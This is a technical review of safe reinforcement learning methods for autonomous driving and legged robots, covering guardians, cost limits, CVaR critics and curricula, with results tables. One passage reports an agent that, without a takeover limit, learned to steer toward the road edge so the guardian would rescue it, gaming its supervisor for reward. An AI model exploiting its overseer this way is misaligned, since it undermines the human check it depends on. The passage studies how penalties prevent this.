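| Method | Training steps | Total training cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Reached destination in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, human guardian | 15,000 | 6.14 | 0.41 | 90% |
| PPO, multiplier | 200,000 | 285.1 | 1.43 | 60% |
| SAC, multiplier | 185,000 | 452.5 | 2.45 | 94% |

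EGPO's total cost was 46 times lower than PPO's and 74 times lower than SAC's. The guardian reduced the cost per step by a factor of 3.5 to 6, and the rest of the difference arose because the agent needed less than a tenth as many training steps. SAC eventually drove slightly better, and its cost in tests was 0.06 per episode, against 0.12 for EGPO. The trial used only one road and one supervisor, so it cannot show how well people would supervise in varied traffic or over many hours.

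### Does the agent come to depend on the guardian?

An agent with a guardian has a reason to drive badly. If the guardian takes over and drives well, the agent collects the reward, so it can earn a high return by provoking takeovers, but it would then be unable to drive well without the guardian.

Peng and colleagues use the Lagrangian method a second time to prevent this. They treat each step under the guardian's control as a cost of 1 and limit the total to 20 per episode. A multiplier raises the penalty when the total exceeds this limit. The constraint therefore limits how long the guardian drives, and the method relies on the guardian to prevent crashes.

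Trained without the limit, the agent learned to steer straight towards the edge of the road, where the guardian would always rescue it. In tests without the guardian, it left the road every time and never reached its destination. An agent trained with the limit reached its destination in 85 per cent of tests, and the guardian took over less and less often as training went on.

The agent therefore risks becoming dependent on the guardian, but penalizing each takeover can prevent this. The Munich lane-changer had shown the same weakness without its safety layer, and Wang's penalty for each correction largely fixed it. Unlike a mask, the guardian also shows the agent what to do in a dangerous position.

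### Exploring boldly within a cost limit

Three studies from 2026 change how these methods behave during training. The first, published in March, addresses a conflict between optimistic exploration and the cost limit. SAC and similar algorithms learn quickly because they reuse old data, and even faster if they try actions whose value is uncertain but might be high. This optimistic exploration does not account for cost.

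COX-Q, the algorithm Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) present in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, explores by shifting the policy's usual action in the direction that looks most promising. It restricts this shift in two steps. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, it first adjusts the direction so that the shift neither lowers the optimistic estimate of the reward nor raises the optimistic estimate of the cost. It then limits the length of the shift. For example, if the limit is 5, the predicted cost is 4 and each unit of movement adds 2, the shift can be at most half a unit. If the predicted cost is above 5 and the shift would raise it, the agent does not explore at all.

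The algorithm also uses several networks to estimate the whole distribution of future costs, and it can discard the lowest estimates. This counteracts the agent's tendency in ordinary training to favour actions whose cost it has underestimated.

The driving tests used SMARTS, another simulator, where the surrounding vehicles respond to the agent. Each collision had a cost of 10 and the cost limit was 0.01, which allows about one collision in 1,000 episodes without discounting. The table shows collisions and road departures during 512,000 training steps, with collisions in 2,000 test episodes in brackets. CAL uses cautious cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration.

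| Algorithm | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, multiplier | 3,697 (331) | 4,969 (183) | 5,513 (195) |
| SAC, multiplier | 1,570 (194) | 1,755 (33) | 1,965 (55) |
| CAL | 1,544 (186) | 739 (23) | 1,675 (36) |
| ORAC | 3,215 (97) | 3,589 (18) | 3,837 (28) |
| COX-Q | 1,665 (99) | 1,123 (12) | 1,794 (21) |

Compared with ORAC, the restriction reduced unsafe events in training by about half to two thirds without making the final policy less safe. It also helped the agent finish the overtaking tests. ORAC ran out of time in 887 of them and COX-Q in none. CAL was the safest method during training, with fewer unsafe events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, but it had more collisions than COX-Q after training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences as small as 12 against 18 collisions could be due to chance.

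More than 1,000 unsafe events per scenario is still far from safe exploration. The best test result, 12 collisions in 2,000 episodes, is six times the intended limit. The researchers chose a limit close to zero partly to keep the agent in the region where its exploration rule applies. They acknowledge that the algorithm does not effectively control the cost early in training, when its cost estimates are unreliable. In their robot navigation tests, where costs were rare, underestimating the cost mattered more than the method of exploration. Crashes are also rare once a car drives reasonably well, so the same problem is likely on the road.

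### A teacher that withdraws as the student improves

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) adjusts the amount of supervision to the student's performance. The task is to reach the rightmost lane of a simulated highway. The teacher, a policy trained in a simpler setting where it earned reward only for moving, drives safely but slowly.

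The teacher reacts to short following distances. The cost is 0 if the gap to the nearest relevant vehicle is at least 1.2 seconds and rises towards 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, 1.2 seconds is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres costs 0.25. Once the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After each round of training, the program updates the threshold:

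$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+0.5\,(r^*-\hat r)$$

where r̂ is the recent share of steps driven by the teacher and r* is a reference value, which worked best at 0.05. If τ is 0.20 and the teacher drove 3 per cent of the steps, τ rises to 0.21 and the student gets slightly more freedom. If the teacher drove 15 per cent, τ drops to 0.15. A lower threshold causes more takeovers, which lower the threshold further, so the student regains control only by learning to keep its distance. The program keeps τ between zero and a fixed maximum.

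The teacher also influences what the student learns, because the training target penalizes actions the teacher would be unlikely to take. This penalty is weighted by the Lagrange multiplier for the cost, so it fades as the student becomes safer. The program gives less weight to the teacher's recorded actions when the student would hardly ever choose them.

Huang and colleagues tested the agents in simulated traffic and on recordings from a US highway. These are the results for medium traffic and for the recordings:

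| Agent | Crashes, simulated | Average speed, simulated | Crashes, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, multiplier | 8% | 20.8 m/s | 39% |
| PPO, multiplier | 5% | 20.3 m/s | 15% |
| EGPO | 3% | 20.7 m/s | 11% |
| Adaptive teacher | 1% | 21.8 m/s | 9% |

The student crashed as rarely as its teacher in simulation, drove 3 metres per second faster and earned over 50 per cent more reward. It also needed fewer takeovers than EGPO throughout training. However, if EGPO had the same slow teacher as its guardian, the comparison put EGPO at a disadvantage, because EGPO assumes a good expert.

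In another experiment, the researchers kept the takeovers but fixed the rule for them and removed the teacher's two other uses. The student then crashed in 39 per cent of tests in medium traffic, far more often than the agents that had no teacher. Restoring those two uses cut the crash rate to 6 per cent, and adding the adaptive threshold cut it to 1 per cent. Takeovers alone thus protected the student in training without teaching it to drive safely. In the recorded traffic, where other vehicles could not react, even the best student crashed in almost one test in ten.

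This teacher also takes over one step late, because the cost of the previous step triggers the takeover. It steps in only after the car has come too close, whereas the guardian in EGPO rejects an action before the car carries it out.

### A cost that changes with the traffic

Most constrained methods use the same rule to assign a cost to a state in every scene, although an identical gap is more dangerous beside a driver who is about to turn. The September study, *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), replaces this rule with a "fear" signal that depends on what is likely to happen next. Several neural networks each predict how the traffic will develop over multiple steps if the car takes a given action. The signal is a weighted average of the predicted collision risk and the uncertainty of the predictions.

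The signal first determines which of two policies drives. It updates two running totals, one for nervousness and one for calm, named after the brain chemicals norepinephrine and serotonin. A long-term policy drives while the calm total is higher, and a short-term policy for emergencies drives otherwise.

Because each total carries over part of its previous value, the switch to the emergency policy may lag behind a sudden danger. Suppose each new total is half the old one plus half the new signal, the weights are equal and fear has long been at 0.1, so nervousness is 0.1 and calm is 0.9. If fear jumps to 0.8, nervousness rises to 0.45 and calm falls to 0.55, so the long-term policy still drives. One step later nervousness is 0.625 and calm is 0.375, and the emergency policy takes over. Brain-SAD learns these settings during training, so the actual delay could be shorter or longer.

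The long-term policy has a cost limit like those above, but its cost combines the usual long-term estimate with the fear signal for each action. The limit stays constant instead of following a schedule as training proceeds, but how much of it an action uses depends on the situation. Moving into a gap might use little of the limit on an empty road and a great deal beside a car that is drifting sideways.

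The emergency policy uses action projection. It calculates how hard the car would have to brake for each vehicle that is close, getting closer and only a short time from a collision. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 30 metres away and has to keep 5 metres clear, it needs to brake at 10² / (2 × 25), or 2 metres per second squared. At 15 metres, it would need to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The set of permitted actions shrinks or grows depending on the braking required.

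Rong and colleagues report that Brain-SAD completed more drives than existing methods, finished them sooner and behaved more consistently over a series of intersections of varying difficulty. The design still relies on learned predictions, so if the networks do not predict that a neighbouring car will turn, fear and cost stay low and the emergency policy does not take over.

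## Widening the permitted actions during training: a small off-road car

Huang and colleagues' teacher gave its student more freedom as takeovers became rarer. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) applied a similar idea to speed, without a teacher, in *RACER*. They trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled rally car to drive as fast as possible around an outdoor course. The car starts under a low speed limit, which rises as the learning program's predictions about what happens at higher speeds become more certain.

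The car learned outdoors instead of in a simulator, so a crash could damage it and a person might have to set it upright. Such crashes are hard to avoid because the fastest policy drives close to the point where the car rolls over. A wide safety margin would prevent rollovers but keep the car slow.

### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

Suppose a car gets a return of 100 for taking a bend fast, except in the 2 per cent of attempts when it rolls over and gets 0. The mean return is 98, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses this over a slower line through the bend with a certain return of 95.

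**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. Here the worst 10 per cent consists of the 2 per cent of rollovers and another 8 per cent of ordinary drives, so its average is (2 × 0 + 8 × 100)/10, or 80. The slower line has a CVaR of 95, so a risk-averse agent chooses it. In symbols,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\mid Z\le\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

Z is the random return, and VaR (value at risk) is the return that separates the worst 1 − α of outcomes from the rest. Setting α to 0.9 averages the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary mean. When many outcomes equal the VaR, as the returns of 100 do here, only enough of them count to fill the 10 per cent.

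An ordinary critic estimates only the mean return, which is not enough to calculate CVaR. RACER's critics divide the range of possible returns into bins and estimate the probability of each. An earlier method, WCSAC, assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, which can obscure the risk of a rare crash. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the example would give an average of about 61 for the worst 1 per cent of returns, but the true average is 0.

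The policy network then learns to choose actions with a high CVaR, calculated at each step from only the return still to come. This is a simplification, because the policy with the best CVaR for a whole drive may also depend on the rewards already collected.

### Counting ignorance as risk

A return can be uncertain for two reasons. Loose gravel may make the same manoeuvre end differently each time (aleatoric uncertainty), or the agent may never have tried the manoeuvre at its current speed (epistemic uncertainty). More experience reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which Stachowicz and Levine consider the main cause of catastrophic failures during training.

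A single critic can make a confident but wrong prediction about a speed it has no data on. RACER therefore trains several separate critics, called an ensemble, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity, as Hu and colleagues' world model does.

RACER pools the critics' predictions before calculating the CVaR, which can give a lower value than averaging the critics' separate CVaRs. Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 100 with certainty, and the fifth predicts a 50 per cent chance of a crash with a return of 0. For the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, the fifth critic's CVaR is 0 and the others' are 100, so the average is 80. When the predictions are pooled, the crash probability is 50/5, or 10 per cent, so the worst 10 per cent of outcomes are all crashes and the CVaR is 0.

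| Crash probability according to one critic (others: 0) | Average of five separate CVaRs | CVaR of pooled predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96 | 96 |
| 20% | 80 | 60 |
| 50% | 80 | 0 |

Once the lone critic's estimate reaches 10 per cent, that critic's CVaR is 0 and the average stops falling, but the pooled value continues to fall as the estimate rises.

Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the critics' CVaRs, and that the gap between the two cannot exceed a measure of how much the critics' worst outcomes differ. Critics can disagree without producing a gap. For example, if CVaR is the mean of the worst half of outcomes, and one critic predicts returns of 100 or 50 with equal probability while another predicts 100 or −50 with equal probability, the pooled CVaR and the average are both 0. In randomly generated examples, the gap still followed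 the disagreement closely.

Networks with different parameters may make similar predictions for actions absent from their training data. RACER therefore also trains its critics to spread their predictions more widely for actions beyond the current speed limit and less widely for actions within it.

During one simulated rollover, only one critic detected the danger in time. The mean prediction stayed high, but the pooled CVaR dropped immediately. In another case, the car began to tip but stayed upright after the policy steered downhill, in the direction of the roll, as experienced off-road drivers do.

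*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows why a risk-averse agent also needs to estimate how much it doesn't know. An agent plans a drive from a fixed set of data and can take a short route through a hazard that appears in the data only a few times. If it maximises CVaR using a single best estimate of the crash probability, it behaves unsafely until the data contain enough observations of the hazard. An agent that considers a set of plausible probabilities avoids the short route even before the data contain a crash.

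### How the speed limit rises

The agent chooses a steering angle and a target speed. It can always steer fully, but a smooth function keeps the target speed between a lower limit v⁻ and an upper limit v⁺:

$$\text{softclip}(a)=\eta\tanh\!\Big(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\Big)+\mu,\qquad \eta=\frac{v^+-v^-}{2},\quad \mu=\frac{v^++v^-}{2}$$

With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, a request for 3 becomes 1.96 and a request for 1.2 stays at 1.20. If the upper limit rises to 3, the same requests become 2.64 and 1.20. The car can then drive faster where the policy was already asking for more speed, but its slower driving hardly changes, so what the policy learned at low speeds remains useful. The function is a smooth form of action projection.

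Because the function is smooth, the program can calculate how a small change in the upper limit would affect the CVaR. It averages this effect over situations the car has been in and moves the limit in the direction that raises the CVaR.

For example, suppose the limit is 2 metres per second and driving at the limit gives a guaranteed return of 100. At 2.1, all five critics predict a return of 105 if the car stays upright, but one also predicts a 20 per cent chance of a rollover, which would return 0. The pooled crash probability is 4 per cent, so the mean return at 2.1 is 100.8, and a program that used the mean would raise the limit. RACER keeps the limit at 2 because the pooled CVaR for the worst 10 per cent is only 63. With more experience near the limit, that critic's estimate of the rollover risk might drop to 2 per cent. The pooled CVaR at 2.1 would then be 100.8, and RACER would raise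 the limit.

RACER loosens its limit without a fixed timetable, adjusting it throughout training, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm raised the weight on value in fixed steps and checked the risk after each one. The same limit applies everywhere on the course, so the policy still has to learn to slow down for rough ground.

### Twenty minutes with a real car

The real course was a figure of eight marked by GPS checkpoints. The car received measurements of its own motion and the directions to the next two checkpoints, and earned reward for its speed towards the first of them. Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with FastRLAP, an earlier system for the same kind of car that uses SAC. The learning curves cover about 20 minutes of driving.

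| | FastRLAP (SAC) | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER ended up 14 per cent faster with half as many failures, and neither of its failures happened at high speed. Speed matters for the hardware because a car moving at 2 metres per second has four times as much kinetic energy as one moving at 1. By design, a low initial limit means early failures are likely to be slow. The car also avoided high-speed failures after the limit was raised.

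These counts are too small to prove much. If both systems were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about one time in three, and FastRLAP would have both of the high-speed failures one time in four. The results also come from a single course, with no indication of how much they would vary between training runs.

*ReBound* (2026) instead keeps the speed limit of another tenth-scale car at 3.0 metres per second on both real courses. The car recovers from collisions by itself, so people only have to place it on the course and swap its batteries. Crashes are easier to deal with as a result, although they are no less frequent. That is reasonable for a small car but not for one with passengers.

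### What the moving limit contributed

The simulated experiments give stronger evidence. A four-wheel-drive car with suspension drove towards randomly placed goals on flat or bumpy ground. Rolling over counted as a failure. Each agent trained for 250,000 steps, and Stachowicz and Levine averaged the results over five runs.

| Agent | Flat: failures | Flat: final speed | Bumpy: failures | Bumpy: final speed |
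|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 m/s | 265 | 3.99 m/s |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 m/s | 445 | 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without moving limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |

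Most of the improvement came from the risk-averse objective and the critics that support it. On flat ground, they reduced failures by 62 per cent, from 287 to 108, and raised the final speed by 18 per cent. The moving limit then cut the remaining failures by 36 per cent, to 69. The results were similar on bumpy ground, where the objective and critics reduced failures by 58 per cent and the limit then reduced them by another 34 per cent.

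The final policy trained without the moving limit was slightly faster on both surfaces, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The limit mainly prevented failures early in training, when the agent without it was already driving fast and crashing often.

These figures depend on the order in which Stachowicz and Levine added the changes to ordinary SAC. The moving limit might have prevented more failures if they had added it first, but the table doesn't include an agent with only that change.

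Removing the special treatment of epistemic uncertainty caused more failures than removing the moving limit did. This is plausible because both the policy and the limit rely on those uncertainty estimates. Without them, the limit can rise before the agent has learned how the car behaves at higher speeds.

The safety critic, which is similar to but simpler than the filter in Nuro's system, draws actions from the policy until one has an acceptably low estimated risk. It reduced failures by only 15 per cent on flat ground and 27 per cent on bumpy ground, where it also slowed the car. Its designers had meant it to learn from unsafe data collected beforehand, but here it had none and had to learn about rollovers as they happened. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that this may have limited its accuracy.

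RACER was also tested on a simulated running robot that had to stay upright. The robot fell 11 times with RACER and 152 times with SAC, and it ran faster with RACER. It fell only once with a planning method that used a learned model of the robot, but that method had an estimated 1,000 failures on flat ground in the driving tests.

### Does an agent that crashes less learn better?

RACER had fewer failures than SAC and also drove faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that having fewer crashes helped it drive faster, because a critic trained on many crashes must use some of its capacity to represent these extreme outcomes, which leaves less for distinguishing between good ways of driving.

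Ordinary critics make the problem worse because they learn by reducing the squared error of their predictions. If a prediction is off by 100 for a crash and by 5 for an ordinary drive, the crash counts 400 times as much. A few rollovers can distort the estimates for many safe actions. On a real car, crashes also interrupt training and may change how the vehicle handles.

The agent trained without the moving limit had 57 per cent more failures than the full system on flat ground but was not measurably slower. This counts against the simple explanation that preventing crashes during training makes the final policy faster. RACER's advantage over SAC may come partly from its critics, which learn the whole distribution of returns.

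Risk aversion itself did help, up to a point. When Stachowicz and Levine varied α, the car drove faster and failed far less often at about 0.9 than at 0, but its speed dropped sharply at 0.95 and above.

A likely reason is that extreme caution gives moderate and severe danger the same score. With α = 0.99, the CVaR includes only the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. If one of five critics predicts a 5 per cent chance of a crash and the rest predict none, the pooled probability is 1 per cent and the CVaR is 0. A bend with a 50 per cent chance of a crash has the same CVaR. The agent has no reason to prefer the safer bend, and it may learn to avoid both by driving slowly. Estimates of the worst 1 per cent are also based on very little data.

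### Why this is not a safety guarantee

RACER still rolled over about once every 3,600 steps on flat ground. Stachowicz and Levine say they aim only to reduce failures enough to obtain the best final performance, not to provide a true safety constraint, which they say full-scale autonomous driving would need. They think eliminating failures would probably require more knowledge of the task than the agent starts with.

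Like other loosening schedules, RACER needs a safe set of actions to start from. Low speed is a good choice for a small car on open ground, but it may not be in traffic. A car limited to 30 km/h could cause a collision when it enters a motorway, so a designer would have to find another way to order actions from cautious to risky.

### Gradual and sudden loosening

In *SafeExplorer* (July 2026), Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues tested how the shape of a loosening schedule affects training. They used simulated legged robots and counted falls as failures. Their schedule widened the range of states in which the agent could act for itself, whereas RACER's widened the range of speeds.

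The safe region is a range of heights and tilts around the robot's normal upright pose. The learning policy controls the robot inside this region. If the robot leaves it, a recovery policy trained beforehand takes over and tries to return the robot to standing. The region starts very small and grows during training, so the learning policy gradually handles less stable positions.

SafeExplorer uses PPO, which assumes the policy it is updating chose every action in the data. SafeExplorer therefore updates the learning policy only on the steps where that policy acted, although what happens after a recovery still counts towards the value of the earlier actions. A separate term trains the policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only when the recovery succeeded.

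Daneshmand and colleagues compared four schedules on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with ten training runs each:

| Growth of the safe region | Reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,938 | 1,058 |
| Logarithmic | 3,055 | 1,120 |
| Four sudden steps | 1,601 | 5,796 |
| None: constant and wide | 305 | 30,305 |

Starting with the wide region caused 29 times as many falls as widening the region linearly, and the robot hardly learned to walk. The linear and logarithmic schedules did about equally well, so the exact curve mattered little as long as it was smooth. Widening the region in sudden steps caused more than five times as many falls as widening it linearly and reduced the reward by almost half.

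The region's maximum size is 0.56, so four equal steps would add 0.14 each. The linear schedule spreads the same growth over almost 1,000 policy updates. After a sudden step, the policy has to control the robot in many positions where the recovery policy had always taken over. This probably explains the extra falls, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

In a related test, the safest option for Ant was a small region that never grew. With the region fixed at a quarter of the standard maximum size, the robot fell only four times in training, because it barely learned to move. Its reward of 990 was about what it would get for standing still, since it receives 1 point per step for staying healthy and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

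A schedule is not always necessary. On Go1, a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot, a constant region of half the maximum size led to 390 falls and a reward of 5,409. The linear schedule led to 830 falls and a reward of 5,509. However, a designer would have to find the right constant size by trial, and those trials would also cause falls.

A gradual schedule is not sufficient either. In another comparison on Ant, a version with the same linear schedule but no imitation of successful recoveries fell about 35,000 times. Ant's recovery policy was unreliable, so the learning policy needed to pick up some of its skill at regaining balance.

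On Ant, SafeExplorer had 43 times fewer falls than ordinary PPO, not counting the 17,723 falls that occurred while the recovery policy was being trained. Including them reduces the advantage to a factor of two. Reusing the same recovery policy for several tasks would spread those training falls across the tasks. Daneshmand and colleagues mention an emergency stop in driving as a possible application, but they tested only walking and running robots in simulation.

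*Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) does change a car's speed target suddenly during training. At first, the agent earns reward for matching the speeds of a reference racing line. After a preset number of training steps, the target becomes the car's maximum possible speed. This changes the reward rather than the permitted actions, so the agent can still speed up gradually. The poor result for sudden changes on Ant may therefore not apply here.

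### Loosening in familiar situations

A schedule based only on training time treats a familiar road and a strange one alike. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) changes the risk threshold from moment to moment. The driving agent predicts the next state, and its "curiosity" C is the size of the prediction error. The threshold is

$$\tau_t=\tau_{\max}-\rho(C_t)\,(\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})$$

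where ρ scales the error relative to recent ones. With thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, a scaled error of 0.75 gives a threshold of 0.3, and an error of 0.25 gives 0.5. The system therefore intervenes less as its predictions improve, but the threshold tightens again when something unexpected happens.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) adjusts a safety filter in a similar way. It trains driving agents to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. Like RACER, it has an ensemble of critics and maximises CVaR, here for the worst 25 per cent of outcomes, but it averages the critics' individual CVaRs and measures their disagreement separately.

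In the example where one critic out of five predicts a worse outcome than the others, this average is 80 and the standard deviation is 40. The policy learns from the average. The filter sets how strictly it corrects the policy's action by combining the standard deviation with a measure of how unpredictable the worst outcomes are.

The filter is a control barrier function, like the one Wang used on highways. It is looser than standard when uncertainty is below the 95th percentile of its usual range, and stricter above that. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, it tightens twice as fast. In typical conditions, the filter is therefore looser than standard for about 95 per cent of decisions.

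Li and colleagues tested the agents on left turns in denser traffic than in training. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a car "freezes" if it makes too little progress to finish in time.

| Agent | Completed | Froze | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| Risk-averse ensemble, no filter | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
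| Adaptive filter | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

The risk-averse ensemble alone more than halved SAC's violations, and adding the adaptive filter halved them again. With a fixed filter, the car had the fewest violations but usually failed to cross. This also hurt learning, because a stationary car collects little useful experience. Wang's agents, however, reached most of their goals with a fixed filter. Li and colleagues tuned one of their two filter types to minimise violations, which may have favoured settings that stop the car.

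Early in training, the adaptive filter allowed more violations than the fixed filters did, because the car was moving and trying actions near the edge of the safe region.

It also weakens the barrier function's guarantee, because a loosened filter permits a small step outside the safe region. The region includes a buffer around each vehicle, so this step does not necessarily cause a collision, but the original proof no longer applies.

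Li and colleagues got the best results with moderate risk aversion, when the agent considered only the worst 25 per cent of outcomes. At 10 per cent, the agent treated ordinary situations as hazardous and froze. When it considered all outcomes equally, violations rose. RACER worked well with the more cautious 10 per cent setting, so a designer cannot simply copy the value from one task to another.

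All the junction tests took place in simulation. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) moves closer to RACER's original setting by training a policy on a real ground vehicle. A person first drives the vehicle around obstacles 24 times, and the policy learns from the recordings. The policy then continues learning as the vehicle practises passing obstacles that are blocked on one side, while a safety filter checks its plans and a controller turns them into steering and speed commands. The aim is for the policy to need fewer corrections from the filter as it learns.

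## Starting with loose cost limits and tightening them: a simulated car robot

RACER raised its car's speed limit during training, whereas a tightening schedule starts with a loose cost limit and gradually lowers it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this approach and tested it on a simulated wheeled robot. The resulting policies earned more reward than policies trained under the strict limit throughout. In one small test, however, the loose early limit led agents to a route that the final limit forbids.

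### One task with two limits

The setting has two CMDPs that differ only in the cost limit. A training limit d_t applies for the first B episodes, and a stricter deployment limit d_d applies afterwards. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those that meet d_d. In a simulator, the designer can set d_t to infinity.

Shperberg and colleagues compare this to training rescue workers. In a real rescue, a worker may have three minutes in freezing water before hypothermia sets in. In training, the worker can practise in warmer water for up to 15 minutes and gradually get faster.

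The usual approach is to enforce the cost limit d_d from the first episode. The cost-limit curriculum (CLiC) keeps the learning algorithm and changes only the limit it has to meet. CLiC has been combined with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost.

### Three fixed schedules

If p is the fraction of training completed, each fixed schedule has the form

$$d(p)=d_d+w(p)\,(d_t-d_d)$$

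where the weight w falls from 1 to 0. The three versions are

$$w_{\text{lin}}=1-p,\qquad w_{\text{cos}}=\cos\frac{\pi p}{2},\qquad w_{\text{exp}}=\frac{e^{-p}-e^{-1}}{1-e^{-1}}$$

With a training limit of 100 and a deployment limit of 25, they give these limits:

| Training completed | Linear | Cosine | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 81.3 | 94.3 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 78.0 | 53.3 |
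| 75% | 43.8 | 53.7 | 37.4 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average | 62.5 | 72.7 | 56.4 |

The cosine schedule keeps the limit loose the longest, then lowers it by almost 29 in the last quarter. The exponential schedule tightens the limit fastest at the start. None of the formulas works with an infinite starting limit, so Shperberg and colleagues suggest running the agent for a few episodes and setting the starting limit from the costs it incurs.

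### Two rivers

Two small grid worlds show when starting with a loose cost limit helps and when it hurts. In both, the agent has to reach a goal tile, and each time step on a river tile adds 1 to the cost.

In the first grid, the agent must cross at least five river tiles and the limit is 5, so the only solution is to walk straight across. Under the strict limit, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned to stay at the starting position. With any of the three fixed schedules, both found the way across.

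A rough calculation shows why it is hard to learn under the strict limit. Suppose an untrained agent steps into the water and then chooses at random between turning left, turning right and moving forward. It needs five forward moves in a row to get out within the limit, which happens on average once in 243 attempts. In nearly every other attempt, it learns that being in the water is penalized, so it may stop entering the river before it has ever reached the goal. Under a loose limit, it can take extra steps to cross, discover the reward and then learn to cross in fewer steps.

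In the second grid, the agent may step on only one river tile, but it can reach the goal by walking round the water. Strict training succeeded with both algorithms. All three fixed schedules failed with both, and the agents learned a policy that broke the final limit.

| Training | Five tiles needed, five allowed | One tile allowed, dry route available |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit throughout | Stays at the start | Walks round the water |
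| Fixed tightening schedules | Crosses within the limit | Breaks the limit |

In the first grid, the best policy under the strict limit is a refined version of what the agent learns under the loose one, but in the second grid it takes a different route. CPO and PPO change a policy only slightly at each update, and a route slightly closer to the bank may still break the limit. An agent that has learned to wade across can therefore get stuck on that route.

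A driving agent might learn to turn left through four-second gaps in traffic. If the final limit requires five-second gaps, the agent needs only a small adjustment. If the final limit rules out turning left at that junction, the agent needs a new route, and practice at short gaps has not prepared it to find one.

### Tightening only when the agent is ready

CLiC's dynamic version adjusts the limit according to the agent's recent behaviour. It compares the average return and cost over the latest W episodes with the averages over the W episodes before. If each has changed by no more than 10 per cent, it treats the policy as settled. It then does one of two things. If the average cost C̄ is within the current limit, it sets a new limit for the next episode, b being the current one:

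$$d\leftarrow\max\Big(d_d,\ \bar C-\frac{\bar C-d_d}{B-b}\Big)$$

If the cost is above the limit, it adds noise to the policy so that the agent tries other actions.

Suppose the limit is 100, the target is 25 and 430 episodes remain. The average cost was 70 in the earlier window and 68 in the latest, and the return has barely changed. The new limit is 68 − 43/430, or 67.9. Nearly all of this drop comes from lowering the limit to the agent's current average cost. The extra step toward the target is tiny until the last few episodes, so until then the limit falls quickly only if the agent's cost falls too.

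With this version, both algorithms found the dry route in the second grid. The noise probably helped. Once the limit drops below the cost of wading across, an agent that has settled on wading is over the limit, so the program makes it explore instead of tightening the limit further.

*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) uses a different test of readiness. An episode earns reward only if its total cost stays within the limit, so an untrained agent under a strict limit may never earn reward to learn from. Before each update, the program runs the current policy several times. Among the limits at which the average reward still reaches a chosen threshold, it picks the one closest to the target limit.

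Suppose the target is 25, reaching the goal earns 1 point and the threshold is 0.3. In ten trial runs, six reach the goal, at costs of 30, 42, 55, 61, 70 and 90. At a limit of 55, three of the ten runs earn the point, which meets the threshold, so the program sets the limit to 55. The limit falls as the agent learns lower-cost routes.

This method does not wait for the policy to settle, but it could stall in the second river grid. If every run wades through five tiles, the program leaves the limit at 5. The agent then earns full reward, so training does not favour another route. In Tzannetos and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a binary tree, the method sped up learning compared with a strict limit from the start. They also tested it on navigation tasks and on language models solving mathematics problems in fewer words.

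### How much cost training can add up to

If training takes place in the real world, the designer also needs to know the total cost of the lax phase. CPO comes with a bound on how far each update can exceed its limit. By adding these bounds, Shperberg and colleagues show that the total cost under the linear schedule is at most

$$\frac{B(d_t+d_d)}{2}+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_b}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

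The first term is the number of episodes multiplied by the average limit. In the second, δ is the maximum size of an update, γ is the discount factor, and ε_b measures how much an update can change the expected cost of acting in the worst state.

For 1,000 episodes with a limit falling from 100 to 25, the first term is 62,500, compared with 25,000 for a constant limit of 25. A designer can also choose the starting limit to fit a maximum total. If the total must not exceed 50,000 and the second term is negligible, the limit can start at 75 and fall to 25.

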